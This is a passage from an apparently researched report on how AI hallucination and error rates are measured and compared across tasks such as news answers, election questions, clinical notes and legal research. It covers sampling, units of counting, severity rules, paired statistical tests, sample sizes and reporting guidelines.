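Prompts labelled "production" may also not be a typical sample. OpenAI tests for harmful content with a set called "Production Benchmarks", which it also describes as representative of production data but made difficult on purpose. In a later addendum about emotionally sensitive conversations, OpenAI warns that error rates on this set "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI gives no such warning about the factual error rates, but it doesn't explain how it selected the prompts used to measure them.

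The system card also reports results for set questions, which show how much the error rate depends on the test. On SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions with short answers, GPT-5-thinking gave false answers to 40% of questions when it had no web access. That is almost nine times its share of false claims in ChatGPT's traffic. Besides the lack of web access, the questions were different, and each answer was a single fact instead of a paragraph that might include several easy ones. The gap between the two tests is much larger than the gap between the four models in the traffic test, which differed by less than a factor of three.

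### Thirty news questions in 14 languages

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger external test, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They worked in 14 languages and evaluated 2,709 answers.

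Questions such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences. The project team chose questions that most participants had covered in their own reporting, and did not select for difficulty. Each prompt began with a request to use the broadcaster's sources where possible.

271 journalists reviewed answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, editorialising and context. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it "could materially mislead the reader", a test close to the one for a material error in a clinical note. Each broadcaster then checked that its journalists' ratings of "significant" were justified. This check would remove doubtful ratings but would be less likely to find problems the journalists had missed.

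Some of the errors were plain. Weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law doesn't regulate it.

The broadcasters have a stake in the result. They want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, was among the media organisations suing OpenAI at the time.

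### How much of the 45% concerned false statements

The first key finding in the EBU (2025) press release is that 45% of answers had a significant problem. But only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. The other 25%, more than half of the answers counted in the 45%, had a different kind of significant problem.

Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of all answers. Some answers had both sourcing and accuracy problems. The published percentages imply that between 11% and 25% of all answers had a significant sourcing problem but no significant inaccuracy.

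| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. That advantage was offset by its quotations, which had significant problems in 20% of the answers that contained one. Counting both kinds of error, all four assistants had rates of significant accuracy problems between 18% and 22%.

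The test's rule on links helps to explain Gemini's 72%. An answer with no link to a specific page automatically counted as having a significant sourcing problem, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. If Gemini correctly replied that Türkiye is not in the EU but gave no link, the answer would have counted towards the 45%.

The wording of the prompts may also have affected the results. In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check, for example by writing "according to CBC News" above a list of links to other sites. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have been reacting to the request for a particular broadcaster's sources. Most people don't add such a request, so they may see this problem less often. Excluding Gemini's answers, about 34% had a significant problem.

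Sourcing problems still matter, because readers who follow a link that doesn't support the claim can't easily find out whether the claim is true. Lawyers have the same difficulty with misgrounded citations. Some assistants also made up links to pages on broadcasters' sites, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted its articles.

### A different 30 questions, and a different year

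The results depended heavily on which questions were chosen. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Assistants did worst on changing stories, detailed figures and matters of opinion. The 2,709 answers are a large sample of how these assistants handled the 30 questions, but those questions cover only a small part of the news.

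The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so its own results allow a rough comparison over time. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance.

The questions probably became easier, though. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories. On the other hand, the BBC used paid versions of at least three assistants in the earlier test and free versions in the later one, which may have hidden some improvement.

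In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure, although the answers behind it were more than a year old. This suggests that the EBU had no newer international results.

### Questions about elections and voting

Voting is a clear choice for a topic-specific test, because someone who gets the wrong deadline may lose the chance to vote. But the headline figure from an election test can cover several kinds of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study in which four chatbots answered more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, but only about 36% contained a factual error. As with the broadcasters' 45%, more than half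 of the failing answers were counted for reasons other than false statements. The 90% and 36% figures pool the four chatbots' answers, so they don't show how often any one chatbot was wrong.

A test can also miss answers that are true but not very useful. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, put voters' questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that the tools pointed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time and often gave incomplete answers.

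According to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, Google began replacing some written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, while the study was running, especially for election queries. A list of links contains no claims of its own, so this kind of change can lower the error rate, as refusals do, even if the remaining summaries are no more accurate.

### The developer interface and the consumer product

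Some studies test a model through its developer interface instead of the website or app the public uses, and this can change the error rate.

Companies can use a developer interface to build a model into their own software, and researchers can use it to send thousands of questions automatically. But the app that the public uses can add instructions, web search and other features to the same model. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that ChatGPT can browse the web by default, whereas many requests through the developer interface don't use browsing. OpenAI's error rates for ChatGPT traffic, measured with browsing on, therefore don't apply to a company that uses the same model without browsing.

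Elections make this difference larger. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in October that ChatGPT now included details of registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with state and local officials. The bare model may lack these details, so a researcher who sent it election questions could record errors that ChatGPT's users would not see.

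In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces. A majority of the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. The organisers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that answers from these interfaces can differ from those of the web versions.

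Testers can measure how much the interface matters by putting the same questions to the web and developer versions on the same days and publishing a separate error rate for each. If 30% of answers were wrong through the developer interface and 20% on the web, testers would need about 300 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Which of the two rates matters depends on who needs it. The EBU and BBC wanted to see what an ordinary user would see, so they used the free consumer versions with default settings and started a new chat for each question. A county that plans to build a voter helpline on Claude needs the rate measured through the developer interface, with the county's own instructions and sources in place.

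## Comparing rates across tasks and models

Even careful researchers quote error rates side by side when the rates measure different things. In *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026) write that reported hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, but they don't say what either figure is a share of. The lower figure matches the share of sentences with hallucinations in CREOLA, and the same results could mean that about 30% of notes contain a hallucination.

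### The ten cases side by side

The table gives a headline rate for each case. Chat assistants have two rows because OpenAI and the broadcasters ran separate tests. The US veterans' study is missing because it produced quality scores instead of an error rate.

| Task | Sampling frame | What counted as an error | Reviewer | Severity rule | Output | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (CREOLA) | 450 notes, mostly of the same 25 mock consultations | Sentence that the transcript does not support | Two doctors per note | None for this rate | Draft | 1.47% of sentences |
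| Clinical notes (*Beyond Literal Summarization*) | Notes of 100 anonymised consultations | Claim neither stated nor reasonably inferred | AI checker | None | Draft | 9.1% of claims |
| Clinical notes (Fox and colleagues) | 565 notes of 142 simulated consultations | Any error that the reviewers could not excuse | Three AI models | Low-importance errors removed | Draft | 31.3% of notes |
| Clinical notes (UC Davis) | 356 notes that doctors rated, out of 7,545 | Omission, hallucination, accidental inclusion or bias | Treating doctor | 4 or 5 on a harm scale from 0 to 5 | Draft | 5.3% of notes |
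| Clinical notes (Ontario) | Notes of two simulated consultations from each of 20 vendors | Hallucination | Medical professionals | None | Draft | 45% of vendors |
| Hospital record summaries (Pieces) | Random sample of unpublished size | "Severe hallucination" | AI model, then a physician for flagged summaries | Unpublished | Unclear | Under 0.001%, apparently of summaries |
| Cardiology answers | 1,920 checks of answers to 160 questions | Claim that the guideline contradicts | AI checker | None | Draft | 4.1% of claims |
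| Replies to patients | 100 drafts answering simulated messages | Risk of severe harm | Six oncologists | Severe harm | Draft | 7.1% of ratings |
| Legal research | 202 deliberately hard questions | False statement, or citation that does not support the answer | Research team | None | As shown to users | 17–33% of responses |
| ChatGPT answers | Prompts modelled on real use | Factual error | AI model with web access | "Major", undefined | As shown to users | 4.8% of answers |
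| News answers | 30 questions in 14 languages | Problem with accuracy, sourcing, context or opinion | Journalists | "Significant" | As shown to users | 45% of answers |

Every rate except possibly the Pieces figure describes output that nobody had corrected. Organisations with a stake in the result (TORTUS, Augnito, Composo, Pieces, OpenAI and the broadcasters) produced at least six of the 11 rates.

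The rates have seven different units, so sorting them from low to high would be meaningless. For example, Ontario's vendors and the news assistants both have a rate of 45%, but the Ontario rate is the share of companies with a hallucination in at least one of two tests, while the news rate is the share of answers with any significant problem.

### What must match

Two rates are directly comparable only if they match in seven respects.

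| What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Source | One scribe receives a finished transcript, another receives noisy audio |
| Unit | One rate is a share of sentences, another a share of notes |
| Review standard | One reviewer accepts reasonable inferences, another rejects them |
| Error classes | One team looks for omissions, another only for false statements |
| Severity threshold | One team counts every error, another only those that could change treatment |
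| Stage of review | One rate covers drafts, another covers signed notes |
| Product version | One team tested last year's model, another tested this year's |

The errors a tool can make depend on the source material it receives. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which scribes with video made almost none of the omissions that scribes with only audio made. If a patient holds up a box of tablets without reading the label aloud, only the video records the label.

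When a study doesn't check for a type of error, the rate of that error is unknown, not zero. The audit of three scribes did not cover stigmatising language or wrong drug and code terminology. Doctors at UC Davis reported bias in 1.1% of notes, but the lack of such findings in the audit doesn't show that its three products did better.

A severity threshold can be hard to spot in a headline figure. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that advertised a 90.2% rate for capturing information from consultations but counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

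Comparisons often can't match product versions because researchers don't know which version they tested. The three scribes in the audit showed no version numbers, and the team collected 121 of its 565 notes in June 2026 and the rest in August. Knowing the model's name isn't enough either, because a label such as "GPT-4" can cover versions that behave differently. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) accept this point in *Authors' Reply*, their response to a critic of their review of mental health studies.

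The version of a machine checker can also affect the measured rate. In the audit project, an earlier panel of AI reviewers upheld 37.3% of suspected errors, and the final panel upheld 10.5%. The models, the notes and the search for errors all changed between the two panels, so the team can't attribute the fall to any one of them.

NHS England tells hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and suggests comparing reported with observed performance. If a hospital finds errors in 20% of notes when its supplier reported 2%, the two may have counted errors differently, and the hospital should check this before concluding that the product is worse than promised.

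### A near-match: CREOLA and the 2026 audit

Both CREOLA and the later audit used PriMock57, the public set of mock UK consultations. In the audit, 99 of the 228 notes of these consultations (43.4%) had at least one upheld error. In CREOLA, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinated, or 191 sentences in 450 notes. One experiment produced 54 of these in 25 notes, so even if the other 137 were all in different notes, at most 162 notes (36%) contained a hallucination. These figures don't by themselves show that the 2023 version of GPT-4 did better than commercial scribes three years later.

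That conclusion depends on which errors count. The audit's 43.4% includes omissions, but CREOLA's 1.47% doesn't. The next table shows the estimated share of CREOLA notes with an error under three definitions. The last two estimates assume that errors occurred independently across notes, so they are probably too high.

| Error counted in the CREOLA notes | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Any hallucination | At most 36% (162 of 450) |
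| Major hallucination or major omission | About 56% |
| Any hallucination or omission | About 98% |

The audit's 43.4% is higher than the first figure and lower than the other two. None of the three is directly comparable to it, because the audit excluded errors of low importance but kept some that were not critical.

The review standards also tend to raise CREOLA's rate and lower the audit's. CREOLA's doctors could mark a correct inference as a hallucination, while the audit's AI reviewers had to dismiss any suspected error they could reasonably excuse.

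The studies would differ in other ways even if their reviewers agreed. GPT-4 worked from accurate typed transcripts, but two of the three commercial scribes worked from audio. The audit covered all 57 consultations, while CREOLA mostly reused 25 of them.

A fair comparison would give each system the same input from the 25 shared consultations and have one group of reviewers judge all the notes. The audit's instructions and code are public, so TORTUS could also run it on its old CREOLA notes. This would remove the difference in review standards, but not the difference between audio and transcript inputs.

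### Comparing two products on the same inputs

A buyer comparing two products on the same task can design the test so that most of the seven conditions match. Each product processes the same consultations, and the same reviewers judge both sets of notes without knowing which product produced them. Converting the notes to a common layout and shuffling them helps hide their source, because reviewers may recognise a product by its headings.

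This paired design also makes better use of the data. Here are invented results for two products that each wrote one note for 100 consultations:

| | B's note has an error | B's note has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's note has an error | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A's note has no error | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Product A has errors in 30% of its notes and B in 20%. In 80 consultations, both products failed or both succeeded, so those cases don't help to separate them. McNemar's test uses only the 20 consultations on which they differed. If the products were equally good, each of those 20 would be as likely to favour A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to five, in either direction, is

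$$2 \times \sum_{k=0}^{5} \binom{20}{k} \Big/ 2^{20} \approx 4.1\%$$

A test that treated the two sets of notes as unrelated would give a p-value of about 10%. Pairing helps because difficult consultations tend to cause errors in both products' notes, and the paired test removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If the products failed independently, they would differ on about 38 consultations, split 24 to 14, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 14%.

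Products do seem to share some weaknesses. In 31 of the 142 consultations in the audit, at least two scribes made the same broad kind of error. But Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three scribes, partly because one received transcripts and the others received audio. They instead use McNemar's test to compare the full review panel's decisions with those of Claude Opus 5 alone. The panel upheld 38 suspected errors that the model had rejected and rejected 25 that the model had upheld, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

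A paired test can still miss a real difference if the sample is small. In *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, five public chatbots answered the same 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis. The analysis found no overall difference in safety, but the intervals were wide, so the results don't show that the five were equally safe. Every chatbot gave some unsafe or potentially misleading answers.

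The researchers recommend generating each answer more than once. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* explains that a language model can respond differently to the same input because it chooses its words partly at random. A single run could therefore make either product look better by chance. Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster, though, so they can't replace additional questions.

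### How many notes a comparison needs

The number of notes needed depends on the gap the buyer wants to detect. For two separate samples with error rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of notes per product is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the products are equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 30% and 20%, this gives

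$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.21+0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 290$$

so the buyer needs about 290 independent notes per product. With only 115 notes each, the chance of detecting the gap falls to about 42%. Fox and colleagues likewise warn that a run on 115 notes, the size of the sample in their experiment on review standards, can't separate two products ten percentage points apart.

The buyer needs a larger sample when several notes come from the same consultation, because their errors can be correlated. If each consultation supplies m notes and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the buyer needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many notes. With three notes per consultation and a ρ of 0.5, the sample doubles to 580 notes per product, which requires about 193 consultations.

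Pairing, which means running both products on the same consultations, can reduce the number of consultations needed. If the products differ on 20% of consultations, as in the example above, about 155 are enough. If they fail independently, the buyer needs about 296, the same as without pairing.

Comparing rates of rare errors requires far larger samples. Telling a 3% rate of material errors from a 2% rate takes about 3,800 independent notes per product. A small clinic can't review that many alone, but several clinics with the same two products could pool their reviews if they first agreed on a review standard.

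### Adjusting for different workloads

Hospitals often have to compare products that different departments already use. One department may see mostly easy cases and another mostly hard ones. For example, product A might make errors on 2% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones, while product B makes errors on 1.5% and 8%. B is better on both kinds of case. But if 90% of A's cases are easy and only half of B's are, A has the lower overall error rate, at 2.8% compared with 4.75% for B.

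| Mix of cases | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Each product's own mix | 2.8% | 4.75% |
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 2.8% | 2.15% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 6.0% | 4.75% |

The first row compares the products on different work. An evaluator can adjust for this by multiplying each product's error rates for easy and hard cases by the same shares and adding the results. On the 90/10 mix, B's rate is 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.15%. B is better whenever both products are given the same mix, because it has the lower rate for both types of case.

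Which product is better sometimes depends on the mix of easy and hard cases. A third product with errors on 1% of easy cases and 12% of hard ones would have a lower overall error rate than B only if fewer than about 11% of cases were hard. A buyer should therefore compare products using its own clinic's mix, and vendors should publish the error rate for each type of case so that buyers can do this.

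According to Fox and colleagues, an NHS evaluation of four AI scribes in acute hospital services found that accuracy varied with the clinical workflow, not with the product.

The adjustment works only if both departments define "hard" the same way, preferably before anyone sees the results. It also magnifies the uncertainty in small groups. If A's 10% rate for hard cases came from five errors in 50 notes, the Wilson interval would run from 4.3% to 21.4%. On the 50/50 mix, that uncertainty alone would put A's overall rate between about 3.2% and 11.7%, so the reviewers might need to sample more hard cases before drawing a conclusion.

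### One score for different tasks

No adjustment of this kind can make a clinical note comparable with a legal answer. A hospital may still need to decide whether to spend its safety budget on its AI scribe or on AI-drafted replies to patients. One option is to give each error a weight for its severity and add up the weights. Here are invented counts of errors per 1,000 uses, with two possible sets of weights for minor, moderate and severe errors:

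| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Score with weights 1, 10, 100 | Score with weights 1, 10, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 200 | 20 | 1 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Replies to patients | 50 | 10 | 3 | 450 | 3,150 |

The best argument for a weighted score is that every simpler figure also contains weights. A plain count gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrong dose, and a rate of major errors gives minor errors a weight of zero, however many there are. Choosing weights openly lets other people challenge them.

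But the ranking can depend on the weights. The scribe scores worse than the replies under the first set, while the replies score more than twice as badly as the scribe under the second. Reviewers also disagree about severity. In the audit, the physician author graded some errors as more serious than the AI model had, while the independent clinician tended to grade errors as less serious than the model had. A total can also hide severe errors, because 100 minor errors count the same as one severe error under the first set of weights.

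Broad risk categories have these problems too. Asgari and colleagues scored risk by combining the severity of harm with the likelihood of an error, and their "medium" likelihood covers 10% to 60%. A product that made a certain error in 12% of notes could get the same risk score as one that made it in 55%.

A more ambitious measure is the expected harm per 1,000 uses. For each level of severity, let d be the share of drafts with an error, m the share of those errors that reviewers miss, q the chance that a missed error causes harm, and w the weight given to that harm. The expected harm is then

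$$H = 1000 \times d \times m \times q \times w$$

and the hospital adds up the results for all levels. Unlike a draft error rate, this measure gives credit for effective human review. It also focuses on what happens to people, which is the reason to care about errors in the first place.

Hardly anyone measures q. Suppose 53 out of 1,000 sent replies contain a material error. If one in 50 of those replies harms a patient, about one patient is harmed per 1,000 replies sent. If the true figure is one in 500, about one is harmed per 10,000. A guess at q can therefore change the estimate tenfold, even when d and m come from good studies.

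The value of w is even harder to agree on across tasks. A false citation may get a lawyer fined and lose the client's case, a wrong deadline may keep someone from voting, and a wrong dose may kill a patient. The measure also leaves out the tool's benefits and how often people use it. A tool with a low expected harm per use can do more total damage than a riskier, rarely used one if people use it a million times a day.

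A single score that weights errors by severity is easiest to defend when one organisation uses it internally, chooses its own weights, and tests whether other reasonable weights would change its decision. It is a poor basis for a public ranking. Published studies should report the number of errors at each severity level so that readers can apply their own weights.

### What a published rate should include

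Three current guidelines already require researchers to report some of the information needed to compare rates. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers healthcare studies in general. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist for tests of chatbots that give health advice. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM covers medical summaries.

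The left column below lists the minimum facts a reader needs to interpret an error rate. The other columns show whether each checklist includes each one.

| Minimum facts | TRIPOD-LLM | CHART | MEDAI-LLM-SUMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, version and test dates | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Source of the outputs and method of selection | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Number of errors, total and unit of counting | Partly | Partly | Partly |
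| Review standard and error classes searched for | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Reviewers, blinding and agreement | All but blinding | All but agreement | Yes |
| Severity rule | No | Partly | Partly |
| Draft or corrected output | Partly | No | No |
| Confidence interval that allows for clusters | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Funding and interests | Yes | Yes | No |

The largest gap in the checklists is whether an error rate applies before or after a person corrects the output. TRIPOD-LLM includes the intended level of human oversight, but a study could report that without specifying the stage of review. None of the three checklists specifically mentions the unit of counting or clusters of related outputs. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM does include 95% confidence intervals, a justified sample size and at least two independent experts for each review.

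When a machine checker produces the rate, the study also needs to report the checker's version, its full instructions and its agreement with human reviewers. MEDAI-LLM-SUMM covers all three. The study should also report how many errors the checker missed in a human-reviewed sample, since overall agreement can be high even when the checker is poor at detecting rare errors.

The three guidelines cover only medical research, so they don't apply to legal tools or news assistants, and vendors can ignore them in advertising. A study can also report every item they list and still use a poor method. All 11 experts who agreed on MEDAI-LLM-SUMM work in one country, and the team had not yet tried the checklist on published studies.

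Many studies fall well short of reporting standards. Khoruzhaya and colleagues reviewed 216 publications on medical uses of language models and found that 211 did not refer to any reporting standard. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* covers 137 articles, of which 99.3% tested proprietary models without giving enough information to identify them. Without that information, other researchers cannot repeat those tests on the same version or tell whether a later result reflects a better model or a different test.
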